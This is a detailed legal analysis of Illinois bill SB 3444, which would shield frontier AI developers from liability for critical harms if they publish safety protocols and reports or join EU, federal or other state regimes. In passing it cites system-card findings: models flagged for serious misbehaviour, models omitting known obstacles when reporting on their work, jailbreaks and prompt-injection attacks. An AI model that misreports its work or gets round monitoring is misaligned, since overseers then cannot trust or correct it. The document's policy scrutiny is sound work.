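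Whether GPT-5 counts as a frontier model could depend on the price of computing. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training it took 6.6 x 10^25 operations. On H100s, that would cost about $92 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $126 million at $2.74, which are on opposite sides of the bill's cost threshold. OpenAI would be a developer in either case, because it also trained GPT-4.5. But if GPT-5 were not a frontier model, OpenAI could not use the shield for a disaster that involved only GPT-5. To use it in such a case, OpenAI would have to argue in court that training GPT-5 cost enough to qualify, and would probably have to open its training records to prove it.

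The bill doesn't limit the shield to American companies, but no Chinese model with a published estimate comes close to qualifying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of the required 10^26 operations, and at $2 per chip-hour its training would have cost about $13 million. Newer Chinese models may be closer. SemiAnalysis' *Chip performance per dollar* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. If a tenth of those were active at a time, Moonshot would have reached 10^26 operations after training on about 60 trillion tokens.

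The Chinese models in the table are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and American open-weight models tend to fall short as well. Epoch AI puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 x 10^25 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 x 10^24. Several of these models exceed 10^25 operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk". Epoch AI's older list has 33 models above that level, only two of which have estimates above 10^26.

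### What "compute cost" leaves open

The RAISE Act as passed defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run, calculated at average published US cloud prices when training began. SB 3444 uses the same term without defining it, which leaves several questions for a court to answer.

One open question is whose prices to use when calculating the cost of training. A company that owns its chips could cite cloud prices to claim the shield, while victims could cite what the company actually paid. The date also matters, because a run of 7 x 10^25 operations on H100s would cost about $83 million at the contract price of October 2025 and $114 million at the price five months later.

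Another question is whether failed runs and experiments count toward a model's training cost. Epoch AI's estimates cover only the final run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was much larger, at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a developer could assign even a small share of such spending to each model, almost every model a large company released would qualify, including its smallest.

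Both tests are also unclear about whether training after the initial stage counts. Developers improve a model with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute in the initial stage than in these later ones, so leaving the later stages out would rarely have changed the result. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly. The natural reading of "trained" includes it, but California's SB 53 removes any doubt by expressly counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also raises the question of whether a larger model's training should count as part of a smaller model's when the smaller one learns from text the larger one wrote.

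The cost test doesn't mention training. A model meets it if it "has" a compute cost above $100 million. A modest model with hundreds of millions of users could cost that much to run, so a developer could argue that it became a frontier model once its computing costs passed the threshold. The wording doesn't rule this out, but the better reading is that the test refers to training costs, because it sits beside a test about training and derives from earlier bills that tied compute cost to training.

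### Who would be left outside

The bill would not have protected a hospital that uses a frontier model to manage its equipment, because the hospital has not trained a frontier model and so would not count as a developer. The same is true of a startup that builds a product on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If such a product contributed to a critical harm, the company that trained the model might have been immune, but the company that deployed the product would not have been.

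It is less clear whether the bill would have covered companies that modify existing models. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 2 x 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The startup did a tiny fraction of the computation, so the most natural reading is that it has not "trained" a frontier model. But the modified model took more than 10^26 operations in total, and the startup performed the last of them. In CNHI's coverage of SB 315, one interviewee said that smaller companies adapting large models typically fall within that law's definition. A startup could make the same argument under SB 3444 to claim the shield.

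The shield would also not have covered makers of small distilled models. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can transfer much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 x 10^24 operations, under 2% of the threshold. The RAISE Act as passed included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. SB 3444 has no such clause, so a company that makes only small distilled models could not use the shield, even if one of them was good enough to help someone build a weapon. If victims also sued the developer of the large model, that developer might be able to claim the shield by arguing that its frontier model "materially enabled" the harm through the smaller one.

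A company's size doesn't affect whether SB 3444 covers it. The bill has no revenue test, so a startup with no customers, a university or a single wealthy person could qualify by paying for one large enough training run. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the enacted California, New York and Illinois laws all use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. SB 315 adds a revenue test of $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

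### "Component of a system"

Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property attorney, criticized the bill's definition of an AI model in a LinkedIn analysis that PPC Land quotes. Her first objection is that the bill, unlike California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act, defines a model as merely a component of a system, so it might cover parts of an AI system that are not AI. The wording also differs from two other Illinois General Assembly bills, an earlier one on foundation models and another from 2026, which both define a model as a "machine-based system."

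The definition is broad, but this would rarely affect who gets the shield, because a component must also pass one of the two frontier tests, and no ordinary database or filter takes 10^26 operations to train. Calling a model a component is also technically sound, since a chatbot combines a model with an interface, safety filters and other software. The EU's AI Act likewise describes models as essential components of AI systems.

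Gurevich also objects that if AI is only a component, "where is the legal subject of responsibility?" But tort law already places liability on people and companies, not on models, and SB 3444 names the developer as the party it protects. She accurately calls the result a safe harbor, but the liability shield in Section 10 creates it, and it would still exist if Section 5 called a model a system.

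## What would a developer have had to publish to earn the protection?

A developer that had not caused a critical harm intentionally or recklessly would earn SB 3444's liability shield mainly by publishing a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. The protocol explains how the company manages the risk of critical harms in general. The report covers one model and must be published when the developer releases that model. Section 10(a) of the bill lists the conduct and publication conditions without an "and" or an "or" between them, but both are required according to the official synopsis, and a judge would almost certainly read the bill the same way.

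### The contents of the two documents

Section 15 requires the protocol to give a "high-level summary" of seven things:

1. how the developer tests for critical harms that it can reasonably foresee
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model poses "a critical risk," how it judges whether a model has reached one, and examples of what it might do then
3. its safeguards against those harms, and how it checks that they work
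4. whether it uses outside parties to assess risks, capabilities or safeguards, and how
5. its cybersecurity, including how it stops insiders and outsiders from taking or altering the weights (the trained parameters) of an unreleased model
6. how it will watch for critical harms and respond to them, if it deploys the model itself
7. how it decides that a model's new risks are serious enough to need further assessment

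A developer could satisfy the fourth item by writing that it uses no outside parties. Only that item has the words "whether and how," which suggests that a developer must have at least some tests, thresholds and safeguards to describe under the others. But the bill sets no minimum for any of them. A company could set its threshold at a model that can design and build a new pathogen with no human help, and nothing in Section 15 would let a judge reject that threshold as too high.

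The transparency report must identify the model and summarize the results of the assessments the developer carried out under its protocol, along with the steps it took to address any risks it found. The developer could leave out the results of tests run outside the protocol, even if one found that the model gave good advice on growing anthrax.

The report also doesn't have to show that the model is safe. A developer could report that its model had crossed a threshold, describe one weak safeguard, and release the model anyway. That would satisfy Section 20, although the report might help victims prove recklessness by showing that the company knew of the danger.

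### Summaries and redactions

The bill does not define "high-level summary" or the plain "summary" that Section 20 requires. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, is an example of how short a summary can be, with seven points in under 1,000 words. One is that the model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on OpenAI's own scale. Another is that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model.

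OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, is the full version. It contains the test results behind such claims and the limits of the tests. For example, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside content, up from 96.23%. A change log records later corrections, including one to health scores that were wrong because of a misconfigured test. The short overview alone would come close to satisfying Section 20, but it would probably need a few more lines on biological and chemical weapons, which it doesn't mention.

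A developer may also redact either document where necessary to protect the model's security, trade secrets or "proprietary information." Redacting for security is sensible, since a list of the nerve agent questions that get past a filter would help an attacker. "Proprietary information" is much broader, and a company could argue that it includes test methods, scores and thresholds. The bill does not require the developer to mark what it removed, explain why, or give a state agency the full version.

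The main check on redactions would be a lawsuit. Victims could argue that a redaction was not "appropriate" or "necessary," so the document did not meet the bill's requirements and the liability shield did not apply. But they could do so only after the disaster, and would first have to obtain the unredacted document from the company they were suing.

### Promises that end at release

The developer must also have "adhered to" its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model." Suppose a company's protocol commits it to a month of testing whether the model helps with nerve agents, but the company tests for only a week to beat a competitor. It would lose the shield, and the victims of a later attack could sue it for negligence, even if the attack had nothing to do with the missing tests. Section 10 does not require a connection between the breach of the protocol and the harm.

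The bill makes no allowance for small breaches either. In a 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days past a three-month deadline, and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Under SB 3444, victims could argue that a developer had lost the whole shield because of a three-day delay, though a judge might well overlook it.

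A developer's safest response would be to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. It could also change its promises, since the bill doesn't set a minimum time for a protocol to stay the same. Anthropic put five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4 (2026). Under SB 3444, a developer could apparently delete an inconvenient test from its protocol shortly before a release and still qualify.

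After release, the developer no longer has to follow the protocol. Suppose a developer promises in its protocol that software will scan conversations for signs of weapons work and that staff will review every flagged account within a day. It releases its model with this system running, but four months later it cuts the review team to save money, and reviews start taking weeks. A user whose flagged account nobody has reviewed then releases a nerve agent and kills 150 people.

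The developer followed its protocol until release and published its report on time, so it keeps the shield. The victims would lose a negligence claim even if they could prove that a reviewer would have stopped the attack. To win, they would need evidence of recklessness, such as a manager's email warning that the backlog might be hiding a planned attack. They would have a better argument if the developer had never built the monitoring system, because they could say the protocol required it before release.

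Developers have a financial reason to cut back on monitoring. OpenAI's safety overview mentions the "significant compute cost" of monitoring Astra for misaligned behavior. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

The conditions also work poorly for harm that happens before release. If an unreleased model caused a critical harm during testing, the developer would have no release-time report, so it probably couldn't claim the shield unless an exemption applied. The bill wouldn't have required any documents at that stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

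### The exemption for similar models

The last sentence of Section 10(a) waives both conditions for some models. A developer doesn't have to publish anything or follow its protocol if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks of critical harm between the new model and a frontier model it has already evaluated "in a manner substantially similar to this Act." The exemption is clearly meant to spare developers from preparing a full set of documents for every minor update.

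Several small upgrades could add up to a material difference even if none is material on its own. Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 laboratory problems that arise in making a dangerous virus, and a difference of less than 10 points is not material. Its first model solves 40, and the developer publishes both documents. Each upgrade then adds 4 points, so the third brings the score to 52, which is 12 points above the first model.

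If the developer evaluates only the first model, the exemption covers the first two upgrades, which score 44 and 48. The third scores 52, which is 12 points above the evaluated model, so the developer has to meet the conditions again.

But suppose the developer evaluates every upgrade and keeps the results private. It can then compare each model with the previous one, and the difference is always 4 points. After ten upgrades the model scores 80, while the only public report still describes a model that scored 40. Victims could reply that an evaluation "substantially similar to this Act" has to include publishing the results, since publication is most of what the Act requires. That reading would solve the problem, but "evaluated" would be an odd word for a requirement to publish.

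The exemption also depends on what a developer expects, and some risks show up only in testing. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes such a case. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's model before its November release and found no distinct jump in biological capabilities. However, an early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier models tested with filters off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so the flaw was in only one layer of protection.

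OpenAI could hardly have claimed the exemption for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it was OpenAI's first externally released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a material difference in capability. But a more modest update could have the same flaw, and a developer that reasonably expected no such difference could skip the tests that would have found the flaw and still keep the shield.

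The exemption doesn't require the earlier model to have done well in its evaluation. A developer that had found one model dangerous could release another equally dangerous one, and the exemption would still apply, though the earlier results might be evidence of recklessness.

OpenAI currently documents small upgrades in more detail than the bill would have required. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models and has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

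### Conditions for a benefit

Section 15 would require a safety and security protocol only from developers that want the shield. The sentence that says "a developer shall create a safety and security protocol" begins "In order to satisfy the requirements of paragraph (1)." A developer that published nothing would not violate the bill, and the bill would give the state no power to fine it or make it publish. The developer would face the same Illinois tort law as it does now.

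Under the bill, the only violation is making a false or misleading statement, or omitting a material fact, in a certification to the Attorney General about a federal testing agreement. The bill sets no penalty for this. It does not make lying in a transparency report a violation, but a developer that did so would probably lose the shield, because a false account is not a summary of the results.

A developer would have to decide in advance whether it wanted the protection, because a report published after a disaster wouldn't count as published "at the time of" release. Most would probably want it, because publishing two documents would cost very little compared with a lawsuit over 100 deaths.

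Other Illinois bills made similar documents mandatory. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) would have required developers to publish and follow a protocol, publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, and hire an outside auditor every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* included whistleblower provisions, third-party audits and a mechanism for reporting safety incidents. SB 315, which Illinois enacted, requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). It also requires annual audits, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

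SB 3444 has none of these, and the gaps would make the two documents less useful:

- **No minimum safety standard.** A developer could release a model whatever its tests showed.
- **No outside check.** Nobody would have to compare the documents with what the company actually did, unless someone sued.
- **No incident reports.** Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, cover disclosures that the bill would not have required.
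- **No whistleblower protection.** Victims might need an employee's help to prove that a developer had skipped a promised test, and the bill offers that employee nothing.
- **No penalty for a weak protocol.** A thin protocol that addressed all seven items would earn the same shield as a thorough one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic already publish

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most prominent positions on the bill, would have had to do very little new work to meet the conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European requirements, and it covers every item in Section 15. Anthropic spreads similar material across its scaling policy, periodic Risk Reports, policy page and documents such as the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

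| SB 3444's condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluations before deployment, based on specific threats | Capability assessments and Risk Reports | Some, for accidents caused by AI agents |
| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research | Little: match them to the bill's definition |
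| Safeguards | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high; published jailbreak tests | One model released with two levels of safeguards | Little |
| Outside parties | Outside experts "may" contribute | External review of Risk Reports | None |
| Cybersecurity | Encryption, multi-party approval and logging for unreleased weights | Detailed plans from 2024, including limits on access to weights | Little: Anthropic might need to update its summary |
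| Monitoring and response | Automated monitoring and an incident response plan | Plans from 2024 for filters, monitoring and fast responses to jailbreaks | Little: Anthropic might need to update its summary |
| Deciding on further assessment | Reviews every six months and lighter tests after some updates | Extra updates on the risks of individual models | None |
| Transparency report | System cards | System cards | None |

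OpenAI's framework falls short mainly because the bill defines critical harm more broadly. The framework addresses incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have to add serious injuries. Its loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 3444 also includes crimes of negligence, such as an AI agent ignoring alarms at a chemical plant. OpenAI would have to explain how it assesses such accidents, which might take some new testing as well as new writing.

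Coverage of nuclear weapons is another partial gap. OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and its framework explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Because the bill sets no minimum standard, repeating that explanation would probably satisfy it on this point.

The close match reflects the bill's origins. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, voluntary company frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, and SB 3444 borrows heavily from the New York bill. OpenAI also had much of the content before Senator Cunningham filed SB 3444. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, dates from the previous April.

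### What the conditions would have added

The best argument for the conditions is that they would give developers a financial reason to keep their promises. Anthropic (2026) calls its own policy a "voluntary framework," and a company that breaks a voluntary promise may face nothing worse than criticism. Under SB 3444, a developer that skipped a promised test would risk negligence claims from everyone harmed in a catastrophe. Those claims could far exceed the penalties in New York's RAISE Act as passed. However, the promise would have to concern something the developer does before release, and the developer would choose what to promise.

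Publication also lets outsiders check a company's work. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, noted two disclosures in the GPT-6.2 card. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had also adjusted what the models refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. Mowshowitz praised the company for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly, but doubted that its precautions around self-improvement would be enough when they mattered most. Such scrutiny depends on detail that a high-level summary could leave out.

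An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that publishing the documents "seems like a very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection. Weil's description is accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have received the shield for documents they mostly publish anyway. The bill might have drawn more new information from a startup training its first frontier model. But the startup could have qualified with seven short paragraphs about a modest set of tests, as long as it ran those tests before release and summarized the results.

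## Which other rules would have counted as compliance?

A developer could also have qualified for SB 3444's liability shield without publishing the two documents in Section 10(a). Under Section 10(b), a developer with a broadly similar protocol would have qualified by agreeing to be bound by certain European Union requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under Section 25(b), compliance with another state's similar rules would also have counted.

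All of these routes were optional. Cutinello (2026) reported in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* that the bill would require companies either to follow the EU requirements or to reach an agreement with a federal agency. But a developer that did neither could have had the same protection by publishing its own protocol and report. It could also have done nothing and stayed under ordinary tort law. The mistake makes the bill look stricter than it was, because it implies that a regulator or a testing body would always have been involved.

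The European and federal routes might have let a developer keep its safety documents private. Section 10(a) requires it to have "published" a protocol, whereas Section 10(b) requires only that it "has produced" one "in a manner substantially similar to this Act." Victims could argue that producing a protocol in a similar manner includes publishing it. The developer could reply that the drafters chose a different verb, so an unpublished protocol is enough. Neither route mentions a transparency report.

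The same routes could protect a developer that had broken its own protocol. A company that cut short its promised testing before release would not meet Section 10(a). But if it had also agreed to the EU requirements, Section 10(b) would still treat it as having complied, and it would keep the shield.

The bill also sets no deadline for using either route, though it expressly sets one for the transparency report. A company might therefore try to sign an agreement after a disaster and before the trial, but a judge would probably not allow that.

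### Agreeing to the EU's requirements

Section 10(b) refers to "safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56" of the EU's AI Act. Article 56 requires the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, to help industry and outside experts draw up codes of practice, but it contains no safety requirements of its own. Companies can use the codes to show that they meet the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission published the resulting *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the bill evidently refers to the last.

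The safety and security chapter applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk." Such a company writes a framework for managing at least four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before putting a model on the market, it tests the model, compares the results with risk levels it set in advance, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must normally bring in independent evaluators. It must also secure the model's weights, monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. When a model is involved in someone's death, the company has ten days to make its first report.

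A company that did all this would do much more than SB 3444's own conditions require, since those set no limit on acceptable risk and apply only until release. But the public might see less, because companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The bill also doesn't require a developer to keep its commitments under the Code. A developer qualifies for the shield if it "agrees to be bound," even if it then breaks that promise to the EU. Suppose a developer signs the Code, skips the independent evaluation and stops monitoring its model, and someone then uses the model to kill 150 people. The AI Office might have a complaint against the developer, but nothing in Section 10(b) expressly takes the shield away. The best argument for victims in Illinois would be that a company that ignores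 its commitments never really agreed to them.

Victims could also argue that signing the Code isn't enough, because the Code is voluntary and its signatories are therefore not "bound." That reading would make the European route almost useless, since the Code is the main thing Article 56 has produced, so a judge would more likely accept a signature as enough.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that had signed the whole Code by August 2025. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, the only chapter that matters under SB 3444. Meta refused to sign.

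### Signing a federal testing agreement

To count as compliance, a federal agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, facilitate evaluations ("such as an assessment of cyber and biological risks"), and allow the government to release information about its evaluations of models that are already public.

The obvious partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements from August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta, again the exception, had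 still not signed in late June, when the White House was pressing it to join, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

| Company | EU safety and security chapter | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | August 2024, later renegotiated |
| Anthropic | Signed | August 2024, later renegotiated |
| Google | Signed | May 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Signed | May 2026 |
| Meta | Refused in July 2025 | Not signed as of 24 June 2026 |

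The known terms of the CAISI agreements fit the bill's access and evaluation requirements well. NIST describes government testing before and after release, along with other research. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so it can see what the models can do. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

It is less clear whether the agreements let the government release its findings. The announcement mentions sharing information and testing in classified settings, but not publication. The original agreements, before they were renegotiated, must have allowed some disclosure, because in late 2024 the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published joint results with its British counterpart for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The new agreements may too, but a developer relying on one would have to check. The bill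 requires only that the government be allowed to publish, so the shield would still apply if it published nothing.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several agencies to design another voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it would comply, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

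An agreement under this order would be a worse fit for SB 3444. It would provide access, but the order's test concerns only cyber capabilities. That might be enough, because the bill gives cyber and biological risks as an example of what to evaluate, though a victim could argue that the word "and" requires both. Disclosure is a larger problem, because the order allows "nondisclosure requirements," so an agreement could forbid the release of information that the bill requires it to permit.

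Nobody outside the arrangement can easily check. Wang reported in August that the White House had finished the framework without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a start date (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted in Transformer, called the decision to classify the details "egregious."

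A separate federal accord from September would not qualify on its reported terms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories, including Meta, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These precautions could be useful, but auditors hired by the companies are not a federal agency with access to their models.

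The value of the federal route also depends on how good the testing is. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million a year. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that officials at the Commerce Department's center, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about independence. Neither problem would affect the shield, because the bill accepts any federal agency and doesn't require the agency to finish an evaluation or the model to do well in one.

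### Certifying the agreement

A developer using the federal route must file a certification with the Illinois Attorney General that its agreement contains the three required terms. The European and state routes do not require a certification. Section 10(c) lets the Attorney General decide the form of the certification. It does not require the developer to attach the agreement or the Attorney General to check it.

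If a developer certified that the government may publish its findings when the agreement forbids publication, the developer would violate the Act. But the bill sets no penalty for that violation and doesn't authorize anyone to sue over it.

The developer would risk more in a later lawsuit. An agreement without the publication term doesn't satisfy Section 10(b), even if it was certified as compliant, so victims who discovered the omission could argue that the shield never applied. To discover it, they would need to see the agreement, and a court might first have to settle a dispute over confidentiality.

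The bill is less clear about a developer that signs a suitable agreement but forgets to file the certification. Section 10(b) grants deemed compliance when the developer "enters into" the agreement, and the duty to certify comes afterward in a separate subsection. The developer could argue that it already qualified for the shield. Victims could answer that this reading would make the certification pointless, because a developer could skip it and keep the shield.

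### Complying with another state's law

Section 25(b) would treat a developer as complying with SB 3444 if it complied with another state's "substantially similar frontier model safety and security framework." The two candidates are California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, whose amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The RAISE Act is now much closer to SB 53 than it was when New York legislators passed it in June 2025. That December, Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the text with SB 53's language. The final amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements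 and enforcement.

| | SB 3444 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations or $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Nobody; it is a condition of the shield | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
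| People harmed | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Liability shield | Yes | No | No |

Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report when they release a new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, neither law requires an independent audit, and only California's protects whistleblowers. Only the state attorney general can enforce either law, but neither takes away an injured person's existing right to sue.

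The California and New York laws do more than SB 3444 in most respects, so a judge would probably find them "substantially similar." The comparison is between safety frameworks, and the documents that the laws call for cover mostly the same topics. This answers an objection victims could raise, that a law imposing duties is not similar to one granting immunity.

The five companies that have probably trained a frontier model all have revenue far above $500 million, so SB 53 very likely binds each of them. If SB 3444 had passed, they could have qualified for the Illinois shield without writing any new documents. This matters most for Meta, which had neither signed the EU's Code nor, by late June, reached a CAISI agreement. Illinois would have taken away victims' negligence claims against companies already following California law without getting any new safety work from those companies.

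The state route is more demanding than the European route in one respect. The developer must be "in compliance" with the other state's law, while the European route requires only an agreement. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, including after release. A company that cut back the post-release monitoring it had promised might therefore violate SB 53 and be unable to rely on Section 25(b).

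Victims would then have to prove a violation of California law in an Illinois court, even though California lets only its own attorney general enforce that law. Proving the violation might not help them, because the company could still rely on Section 10(a), which does not depend on whether it follows its protocol after releasing the model, or on having signed the EU's Code. A developer needs only one of the routes to work, and it can choose after the disaster, when it knows which promises it has broken.

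Smaller companies might have to do even less. Under SB 53, a startup that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million doesn't have to publish a safety framework, only a basic transparency report with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. The startup would be complying with California law, so it could claim the Illinois shield without a safety protocol. A judge might respond that SB 53's rules for small developers are not "substantially similar" to SB 3444. But the bill's wording compares whole frameworks, not the duties of a particular company.

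### Would compliance excuse recklessness?

The most serious drafting problem in Section 10(b) is the phrase "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)." Subsection (a) contains the two publication conditions and the rule that the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If the phrase covers all of subsection (a), a developer that signed the EU's Code could be immune even for harm it caused recklessly.

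Suppose managers at such a company read test results showing that their new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. They understand the danger, switch off the relevant safeguard to save money, and release the model. Someone uses it to kill 150 people. Under Section 10(a) alone, the victims could sue and try to prove recklessness. The company would argue that Section 10(b) makes recklessness irrelevant, because the law treats the company as having met every condition in subsection (a).

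The wording gives the company a credible argument. The exemption for similar models, at the end of Section 10(a), refers only to the publication conditions, waiving "the requirements of paragraphs (1) and (2)." Section 10(b) comes immediately afterward and refers to the whole subsection, although the drafters could have used the same narrower wording there.

The victims' argument is that a person complies with a requirement to do something, such as publishing a document. Not having recklessly caused a disaster is a fact about what happened, and it would be odd to call that compliance. The same sentence about similar models supports this reading, because it uses "requirements" for the publication conditions alone. The bill's official synopsis is of limited use. It says that a developer using a substitute has complied with "these requirements," but the sentence before that mentions both the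 publication conditions and the developer's state of mind.

The victims should win this argument. Illinois judges avoid readings with absurd results, and they narrowly construe statutes that take away common law rights. It would be absurd for a company that deliberately caused a massacre to escape liability because it had signed a European code of practice. The company's reading would also remove the bill's central limit on the shield for most of the companies in the table above. But victims would have to litigate the point before they reached the evidence, and the drafters could have prevented this by repeating the reference to "paragraphs (1) and (2)."

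Section 25(b) raises a slightly different version of the same question because it deems the developer to comply with "this Act" as a whole, but the victims would give the same answer.

### When federal law would end the shield

Under Section 25(a) of the bill, the entire Act, including the liability shield, would stop applying if federal law or regulations set "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. Developers would then face ordinary Illinois tort law again, unless the federal law included its own shield.

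The bill doesn't define "overlapping." A federal law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks would clearly overlap with Section 15. A one-page regulation telling them to describe their cybersecurity might too, since a protocol has to cover that subject. On a literal reading, that regulation would end the protection for every developer in Illinois. No official would have the job of deciding, so the question would probably first come up in a lawsuit, where the victims would argue that the Act had lapsed and the developer would argue that the overlap has to be substantial.

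The timing could be just as contentious. Suppose an attack happens in March, Congress passes a law in June, and the victims sue in September. The bill provides that the Act "shall no longer apply," but doesn't specify whether the developer keeps its protection for harm that occurred while the Act was in effect.

No federal measure had met the test by early December 2026. The June executive order comes closest in subject, but it is neither an act of Congress nor an agency regulation. It also imposes no requirements on developers, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The September accord and its deadlines are also voluntary.

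Congress has considered proposals that would meet it. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer, the draft had transparency rules similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, required regular audits by licensed outside organizations, and would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

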